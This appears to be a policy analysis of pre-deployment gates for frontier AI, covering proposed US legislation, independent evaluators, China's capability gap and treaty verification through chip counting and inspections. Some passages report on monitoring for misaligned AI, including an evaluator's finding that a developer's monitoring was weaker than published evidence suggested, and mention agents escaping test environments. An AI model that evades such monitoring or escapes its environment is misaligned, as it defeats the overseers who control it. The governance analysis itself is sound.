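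*A standard of evidence.* The FRONTIER Act's verifiers would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model with $1 trillion in expected benefits would pass even if it had a 10% chance of causing $5 trillion in damage, because the expected damage is only $500 billion. The FDA also weighs benefits against risks, but a patient in a drug trial consents to the risk and may benefit from the drug. Most people whom an AI catastrophe would hurt have not consented to the risk, so a limit on the risk itself would be more appropriate.

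The law would give an official the power to stop a developer and a deadline for deciding whether to do so. The deadline protects the developer from endless delay, but the law also has to specify what happens if the official misses it. It could copy the rules for drug trials, letting ordinary models proceed after the deadline and keeping those that had crossed a danger threshold on hold.

To check a developer's compliance, officials or their evaluators need access to training plans, internal test results and records of what AI agents did, as well as the finished model. They also need the right to continue checking after approval, because the developer can give the model new tools or train it further.

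To deter a company from breaking a hold, the penalty must exceed G/q, where G is what the company gains by breaking it and q is the chance of getting caught. If keeping its lead is worth $2 billion to a developer and the regulator has a 50% chance of finding out, the penalty must exceed $4 billion. At $10 million a day, a 90-day violation of the FRONTIER Act would cost $900 million. The Kill Switch Act's maximum for the same period would be $1.8 billion. Keeping the offending model off the market would probably deter a company more. The FRONTIER Act also makes wilful violations a crime, which should worry executives more than a fine that the company pays.

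| Requirement | State laws | EU AI Act | Current federal measures | FRONTIER Act (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers above 10²⁶ operations, mostly those with large revenue | Models on the EU market, with extra duties above 10²⁵ | Volunteers for testing, or one company named in an export letter | Developers above 10²⁶, with tiers by revenue and spending |
| Trigger | Reports at release and on internal use, but no stop | Mainly release, plus development for companies that sign the code | Release for voluntary tests, none published for export letters | Imminent catastrophic risk at any stage |
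| Standard of evidence | The developer's own framework | Systemic risk, which the developer assesses first | Classified cyber tests, none published for export letters | A written finding by the secretary |
| Power to stop and deadline | None | The Commission, with no deadline that holds up a release | The Commerce Department, with no deadline | The commerce secretary, with orders that expire |
| Access | Developers' reports, and audits in Illinois from 2028 | Documents, models and source code | Only by agreement | Licensed verifiers inside the largest developers |
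| Penalty | Up to $1 million per violation in California | Up to 3% of turnover, and removal from the market | None for refusing tests, but fines and prison under export law | Up to $10 million per violation per day, and prosecution |

The European Union's power is the strongest in force, but it applies too late to cover accidents inside a laboratory. The FRONTIER Act would cover those accidents, but only in an emergency. No law in the table requires developers to prove that a model is safe enough before they start training or using it.

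### Who could do the checking

Outside evaluators already have much better access than they did a year ago. On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR employees would get access similar to its own staff's. Anthropic compared them to the examiners whom regulators place inside banks. It can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access. In mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

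METR's work shows why this access matters. On October 20, it published a review of Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims of their own. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough rather than because of their training or Anthropic's safeguards. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic kept out of the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A regulator that relied on the published report would have had too favourable a picture.

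In its review, METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, so the models might have passed a gate with a simple pass-or-fail rule. But METR's main reason for agreeing will stop applying as the models improve, and METR was not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Any approval based on limited capability should therefore expire when a more capable model arrives.

Anthropic's comparison with bank examiners is flawed because an examiner has legal authority and can report everything to a regulator that can punish the bank, whereas METR is at Anthropic by invitation and can't order it to stop. Redactions are reasonable in a public report, but the official who decides whether training may continue needs the full version. A law could let evaluators keep publishing redacted reports but require them to send that official their complete findings.

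Another problem is that in Illinois, and under the FRONTIER Act, the developer hires its own auditor, which may be lenient to avoid losing a valuable client. The bill addresses this through licensing and a yearly government report on the auditors' independence. The regulator could provide a stronger safeguard by assigning the auditors and paying them from fees charged to all developers. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that the government could do the assessments itself, since there are only about five frontier laboratories. CAISI would be a natural place to start, but it would need many more staff and would have to recruit from the same small group of experts as the companies.

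Combining embedded evaluators with a regulator that has legal power may work best. The evaluators could find problems that the regulator would miss, but the regulator would have to respond to them, as the NRC eventually did at Peach Bottom.

### Objections to a licensing law

Critics can fairly say that nobody knows how to measure the danger well enough. Suppose that five of every 100 frontier models are too dangerous to continue, and that a test catches 80% of these but also flags 20% of the safe ones. It would miss one dangerous model and stop the other four, along with 19 safe ones, so only about 17% of the holds would be justified. A law could reduce the harm from such mistakes by using a cheap test to decide which models need a closer look, and stopping a model for longer only if that review found a serious problem. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* argues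 that emergency powers also need defined evidence and a named decision-maker. Bad measurement is a problem even without a law, because developers already use the same tests to make their own decisions. The law would mainly change who decides when the results are ambiguous.

Licensing could also protect the leading companies from competition. An application that costs $20 million would take 0.2% of a developer's $10 billion budget, but 20% of a $100 million budget. High thresholds spare small companies, and regulators could charge fees in proportion to spending. It's harder to stop the leaders from shaping the standards, since they have most of the expertise and could recommend whatever safeguards they already use. They have less opportunity to do this if the standard limits risk and lets each developer choose how to meet it than if it lists required methods.

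Frontier AI also develops much faster than most regulators act. An agency that took a year to decide would be reviewing obsolete models. But a short delay does less competitive harm when it applies to everyone. Suppose one developer finishes a model on March 1 and its rival finishes on March 20. If each waits 30 days for a decision, they release on March 31 and April 19, and the leader keeps its 19-day advantage. If only the leader waited, it would lose that advantage. The agency would need enough staff to review both models at once, or the order of its reviews could determine which model is released first.

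Even a uniform delay does some harm. Patients may wait longer for a treatment that a better model would have helped to find, and businesses lose whatever the model would have saved them. These losses are easy to overlook because nobody can identify the people who would have benefited. They are a good reason to limit the gate to a handful of models and leave existing ones on sale, but a weaker reason to have no gate, since a catastrophe could do far more harm than a month's delay and a serious accident could lead to a much longer ban. The drug industry's experience also suggests that vague requirements can delay companies more than the official review does, so Congress could save developers time by making the agency publish what evidence it wants.

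The Commerce Department's treatment of Anthropic makes it harder to dismiss the possibility that officials would use the power against a company they disliked. *US to evaluate upcoming models* raises a related worry, that the government could withhold or alter models for undisclosed reasons. Yet the government stopped Anthropic without a licensing law. A good law could make such abuse harder by applying the same published test to every developer, requiring written reasons and allowing a quick appeal to a court.

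The FRONTIER Act includes several of these protections. It would also make its emergency orders the only way for the federal government to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could still try to use export controls by citing another reason, such as keeping technology from a foreign military. The commerce secretary, whom the president can dismiss, would decide whether to issue an emergency order. A commission like the NRC, with fixed terms and members from both parties, would offer more protection, but only if the president couldn't easily remove its members.

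## Extending a gate to developers in other countries

A common objection to a national gate is that it only moves the race abroad. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* quotes the economist Christian Catalini: "If the US labs pace themselves, why would China wait?" American companies might also take gated work to other countries, as drug companies do with early trials.

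Moving frontier training abroad would be difficult because it needs enormous numbers of chips, and most of them are in the United States. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself. Five American companies owned 71% of the world's total at the end of 2025. Developers already in China are therefore a bigger problem than American companies that might leave.

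### How far behind Chinese developers are

According to Epoch AI, Chinese models trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. In April 2026, CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind.

In July, Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in one set of coding tests, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). In October, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro came within three points of the best American model on Artificial Analysis's index, according to South Korean reporter 박's *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격…문샷AI·딥시크 'AA 평가' 최상위권* (2026). China Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, put the gap at about 3% that month in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026).

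Scores this close can hide a long delay. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 tests and found that open-weight models were four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones. Developers may be training their models to do well on the public tests.

Kimi K3 also did much worse at hacking than at coding. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. On 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, it never gained full control of the target, while the best models did so about 20 times. But it completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards didn't stop it from trying.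 A gate on American models would not have kept that ability from the public, because Moonshot planned to publish Kimi K3's weights within days.

The gap in hacking had also narrowed. The British institute found that leading open models were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months through most of 2025 (Clark, 2026, in *Import AI 465*).

By late November, Chinese developers were having more trouble keeping up. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported that Z.ai had missed its schedule for GLM-5.5, partly because American companies had become better at preventing *distillation*, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. On November 19, the US Commerce Department also began requiring licences to limit Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in foreign data centres. Moonshot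 expected the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all its overseas computing. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, wrote that Chinese models could be up to nine months behind.

### How long a pause the lead could cover

If American developers with a seven-month lead paused, China might take more or less than seven months to catch up. Tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, argue that the important question is how the gap would change if American developers slowed down. They divide Chinese capability into what China produces itself and what it gets from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips, spying and other routes. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot of using 24,000 fraudulent accounts to extract more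 than 16 million exchanges from Claude, according to Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026).

Gan's formula for catch-up time gives a rough idea of how much China would slow down without new American advances to copy. The table assumes a seven-month lead and the same margin of error as before:

| Share of Chinese progress that comes from copying | Estimated time to catch up | Chance of catching up in a 3-month pause | In a 6-month pause | In a 12-month pause |
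|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 months | 13% | 39% | 92% |
| Half | 10 months | 8% | 22% | 68% |
| 80% | 14 months | 6% | 13% | 38% |

A three-month pause looks fairly safe on these assumptions, and a year-long one looks risky. But nobody knows the real share of copying, and China could respond to an American pause by spending more.

A shortage of chips makes it harder for Chinese developers to accelerate suddenly. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Huawei's large data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee. But American policy could ease the shortage. If the United States exported three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026, China would gain more computing power than it could make for itself until at least 2028, according to the Council on Foreign Relations'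 *China's AI Chip Deficit*. Tight export controls, however, give Beijing another reason to speed up its own chipmaking, experts say in Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China's AI Labs* (2026).

The United States could therefore impose a short hold on its own developers without losing its lead. A longer hold would need China's agreement, and each country would want proof that the other was complying.

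### Checking compliance from abroad

*Verification* means someone other than the developer checks whether the developer is obeying a gate. Across borders, the checker may be a rival state that the developer's own government wants to keep out. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues concluded that states could eventually check large AI projects in six largely independent ways, using features inside chips, devices attached to them, and people. They warned that many of the technologies had not yet been built or properly tested.

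*Counting chips* comes first, because a country can't declare its computing power honestly if nobody knows how much it has. A handful of companies make the most advanced chips and the memory they need, so inspectors could start with factory output and follow each sale. Smuggling is the main weakness. Epoch AI noticed that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Its median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total computing power. The number could be anywhere from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

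That uncertainty is large compared with what a single project needs. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and training typically uses about 40% of that, so about 8,000 chips could complete 10²⁶ operations, California's threshold, in a year. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* points out that smuggled chips probably can't close the gap between China and the largest American companies. They could still support several hidden projects that would break a treaty.

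Locating chips could expose some of the smuggling. A trusted server sends the chip a message, and the chip replies using a secret key that identifies it. Nothing travels faster than light, so a reply within five milliseconds proves that the chip is no more than 750 kilometres away. A server in southern Malaysia could therefore confirm that a chip had not gone to China. In December 2025, Nvidia said it had built location software that customers could choose to install. The method doesn't reveal who is using the chip or for what, and a Chinese company can rent chips in Malaysia without moving them. For this reason, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues for "know your customer" rules, like those that require banks to identify their clients.

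Each country would also *declare its large data centres*, and others could check the list against satellite images. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that the site has the equivalent of 81,000 H100s and uses 170 megawatts for computing. The estimate combines satellite images with a model of the cooling equipment, company statements, and data on the chips. Outsiders can therefore already assess very large sites, but at the same power per chip, the 8,000 chips in the example would need only about 17 megawatts and would be much easier to hide in an ordinary data centre or factory. Satellite images also can't show whether a site is training a new model or running an old one for customers.

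Inspections can answer that question. Inspectors would count the chips, compare serial numbers with sales records, and check the developer's log of what the chips did. They could then repeat random parts of a declared training run and compare the results. Suppose the developer divided its log into 1,000 parts and falsified 5% of them. Inspectors who repeated 60 random parts, using only 6% of the original run's computing, would have a 95% chance of catching at least one false entry. But repeated runs rarely match exactly, even on the same chips, and this check can't find a run that the developer never declared. Inspectors would also need a secure place to work where they couldn't steal the model.

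*Hardware that reports its own use* could make such visits less frequent. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting a second processor beside each AI chip, inside a sealed enclosure, to monitor the chip and enforce agreed limits. Current chips can already sign reports about the software they run, but a government with physical access might forge those reports. In October 2025, academic researchers used less than $1,000 of equipment to extract secret keys from Intel and AMD server processors, and showed that this undermined reports from the attached Nvidia chips. A separate device on the network cables might be easier for rival states to trust, because each could inspect its design and neither would have to rely on Nvidia or Huawei.

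*Whistleblowers* can reveal what the machines miss, such as a hidden site or an order to falsify the logs. A treaty could offer them rewards and asylum immediately. But the Soviet biological weapons programme shows that relying on them is risky. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 treaty banning such weapons and then employed tens of thousands of people to develop them. The West learned the programme's true scale only when senior scientists defected, starting in 1989.

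| Method | What it can detect | What it misses | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | Roughly how much computing a country has | Smuggled chips and secret factories | Usable now, with large errors |
| Locating chips | Chips that have left their declared region | Remote users, older chips and stolen keys | Basic versions exist |
| Declaring data centres | Very large undeclared sites | Small sites, and what the chips are doing | Usable now |
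| Inspections | False records at declared sites | Undeclared runs | Counting is ready, but checking training logs needs more work |
| Hardware that reports its use | Forbidden training as it happens | Chips without the hardware, and tampering | Mostly designs and prototypes |
| Whistleblowers | Hidden sites and deliberate cheating | Secrets that staff are too loyal or frightened to reveal | Usable now, but unpredictable |

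No single verification method is good enough, but a cheat would have to defeat several at once, because a secret project needs chips that inspectors haven't counted, a building with enough power, and engineers who keep quiet.

### Small and scattered projects

Better training methods make all of this harder. If efficiency triples every year, a project that needs 8,000 chips today will need about 900 in two years. A treaty would have to keep lowering its limit, and inspectors would have to find smaller and smaller sites.

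A developer can also divide its work among several buildings. Ordinary training needs very fast connections because the chips constantly exchange updates. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind published a method called DiLoCo, which in tests on small models let eight groups of chips train together while exchanging 500 times less data than ordinary training. Eight groups of 1,000 chips would each need only about two megawatts at Horinger's power per chip. Reinforcement learning is even easier to divide, because different sites can generate the model's attempts and send only the results to the site that trains it.

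A treaty could also restrict research into more efficient training, as Larsen and colleagues suggest for a pact between companies. Scientists can do much of that research with only a few chips, so verification would depend heavily on whistleblowers and intelligence agencies. A treaty is most likely to catch projects at the frontier, which still need tens of thousands of chips. It would be much worse at keeping older capabilities from spreading.

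### Why countries stay in a treaty

No world government can force a country to keep an agreement, so the economist Scott Barrett studies treaties that are *self-enforcing*, meaning no member would do better by leaving. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), he found that such treaties tend to attract few members when cooperation would bring the greatest gains.

A small example loosely based on his model shows why. Suppose that ten countries can each hold back dangerous work. A country that holds back gives up 5 units of benefit, and every country, including that one, gains 2 units from the added safety. If all ten hold back, each has a net gain of 15. But if any one country stopped while the others continued, it would keep the 5 units and lose only 2, for a net gain of 18.

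A treaty with three members is stable because each member gains 1 and would get nothing if it left, since the other two wouldn't find it worthwhile to continue. A treaty with four members isn't stable, because a member that leaves can rely on the other three to continue and raises its gain from 3 to 6. The treaty therefore ends up with three members that gain 1 each, while the seven countries outside gain 6 each.

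A *minimum participation rule* could break the deadlock between conditional promises. Under such a rule, the treaty takes effect only after a certain number of countries have joined, so no country has to hold back first. But a country will believe the rule only if the others would really abandon the treaty should that country stay out. In the example, nine countries could gain 13 each by going ahead without the tenth, so the tenth might refuse to join, expecting them to go ahead anyway.

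Extending a gate to other countries may be easier for frontier AI because so few countries matter. Suppose there are only two, and a country that holds back gives up 5 units but provides a benefit of 3 units to each country, including itself. A country that holds back alone loses 2, but if both hold back, each gains 1. If one stops holding back, the other would lose 2 by continuing, so its threat to stop as well is believable. This works only if each country can see what the other is doing.

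Members can also penalize countries outside the treaty, for example by restricting trade with them. In the ten-country example, leaving brings a net gain of 3, so losing trade worth more than 3 would keep a country in. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, combined trade restrictions with a participation rule. It took effect only after at least 11 countries with two-thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals had ratified it. Members then had to stop importing the chemicals from countries outside the treaty, and later stopped exporting to them. As more countries joined, those outside had fewer trading partners. In 1990, the members also created a fund to help poorer countries pay for the change. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, and by 2009 every member of the United Nations had ratified the treaty.

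Chips could play the same role in an AI treaty, because the United States and its allies control most of the supply. Tarun Chhabra of Anthropic told the US Senate that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools is the "most significant, controllable factor" in whether China catches up (Chhabra (2025)). But the United States already withholds its best chips from China, so China would have little more to lose by refusing to join. The United States would have to offer China some of those chips in return for restraint, which would weaken the US position if the treaty collapsed. Supplying the chips only to sites that both countries monitor would reduce that risk.

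Access to markets is probably a weaker incentive for AI than it was under the ozone treaty. According to Epoch AI, China's six leading AI companies earn only about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. A country also can't easily keep out a model that anyone can download. Ozone treaty members could replace the banned chemicals with substitutes that some of their own companies were eager to sell, but a country that gives up a more powerful AI system has no comparable substitute.

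### A draft treaty

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, have written a full draft of an agreement to stop anyone from building superintelligence until it can be done safely. The United States and China would lead a coalition that limits the scale of training and bans some research. People could keep using today's AI systems.

The draft prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ operations and requires monitoring of runs from 10²² upwards. Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 H100s would have to keep them in a declared, monitored facility. An undeclared cluster could not quickly reach the training limit, since 16 H100s would take about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations. These limits are very strict. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, released in 2023, used about 20 times the computing allowed for a training run, and that DeepSeek-R1 used four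 times the allowed amount.

This would be an indefinite hold, while a staged gate lets developers continue once they have produced the evidence. A low limit makes hidden projects less dangerous, but countries have to give up much more to join. The United States would lose its lead, inspectors might leak secrets, and everyone would go without some useful new AI. The drafters accept these drawbacks because they think racing is likely to be far worse. A government that considers catastrophe unlikely would more easily accept a higher limit that requires checks on only the largest runs.

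### What companies and governments have said

Both leading developers have asked for an international arrangement. In June 2026, soon after Anthropic called for the ability to slow AI development worldwide, OpenAI proposed an international organisation that could help the world take "coordinated action, including slowing frontier development when needed" (Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*).

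"Pacing the Frontier", a petition to the US government from employees of AI companies, appeared on July 28. Its signatories, who include Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, ask the government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for slowing down, but they don't yet ask anyone to do so. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who spoke to many of the signatories, said they wanted the option to pause rather than a pause, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

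The signatories disagree about what should come next. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he signed because he prefers a plan to a panicked response. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that John Schulman of Thinking Machines would rather have the companies design the arrangements themselves before the government steps in. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, objected that the companies "could just stop". The statement is about a race that none of the companies can end alone, so his objection would be fair only if they wanted to slow just themselves.

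Condon reported that in late September, Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed to share information about AI dangers and coordinate on safety. This could help if, for example, one side discovered that its agents could escape a common kind of test environment. But sharing information does not oblige anyone to stop, and Trump made his remark about not "putting on brakes" after the meeting.

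China's government has supported international rules without offering to slow its own developers. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 called for human control of AI and for countries to test and assess the risks. It also opposed exclusive blocs and "unilateral coercive measures" that hold back other countries' AI, which fits the American chip controls. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation, which China wants to base in Shanghai. China's position allows for talks on safety, but China would probably demand relief from the chip controls in any bargain.

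Britain has proposed a compact through the G20. That group includes both rivals, but not Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips.

### Racing or trusting a rival

Supporters of racing fear what an authoritarian government would do with the most powerful AI. Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI and should avoid helping the Chinese Communist Party catch up. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that the company called for tighter export controls in July 2026. If China signed a treaty and cheated successfully, the United States would have given up its lead for nothing. Past cheating, such as the Soviet weapons programme, makes this fear reasonable.

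Anthropic supports both a larger lead and a way to slow down, which are compatible because a country with a larger lead can pause for longer. But trying to stay ahead may persuade China that American talk of restraint is a trick. The Effective Altruism Forum essay *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* criticises Amodei for using the danger from China as a reason to help the United States build powerful AI.

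Supporters of a treaty argue that an AI that nobody can control would harm both countries, whichever of them built it. Leo Gao, a safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race," according to The Next Web.

Much of this disagreement depends on a few numbers. Suppose a country considers a rival's victory half as bad as a catastrophe. Suppose also that a rival who cheats on a treaty without getting caught is certain to win, and that its secret project is as likely to cause a catastrophe as an open race. The table shows the highest chance of successful cheating at which the treaty is still the better choice. All the inputs are illustrative.

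| Risk of catastrophe in a race | Risk if both keep the treaty | Chance that the rival wins a race | Treaty is better if the chance of successful cheating is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5% | 20% | 42% |
| 20% | 5% | 5% | 31% |
| 2% | 1% | 20% | 22% |
| 2% | 1% | 5% | 7% |

People can read the same evidence about inspections and still disagree about signing an agreement. Someone who believes racing is very dangerous can accept imperfect verification, while someone who thinks the danger is small and the American lead is secure would demand near-certain detection, which current methods can't provide.

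The lead also affects how quickly each side must detect cheating. If China is seven months behind, a secret Chinese project would have to stay hidden for months to overtake the United States, and American developers could resume work if inspectors found it in time. China would have no such time, because an American developer that cheated would already be ahead. China would therefore need faster and more intrusive checks on American laboratories than the United States would need on Chinese ones. American companies that want a verifiable pause would have to accept inspectors whom Beijing trusts.
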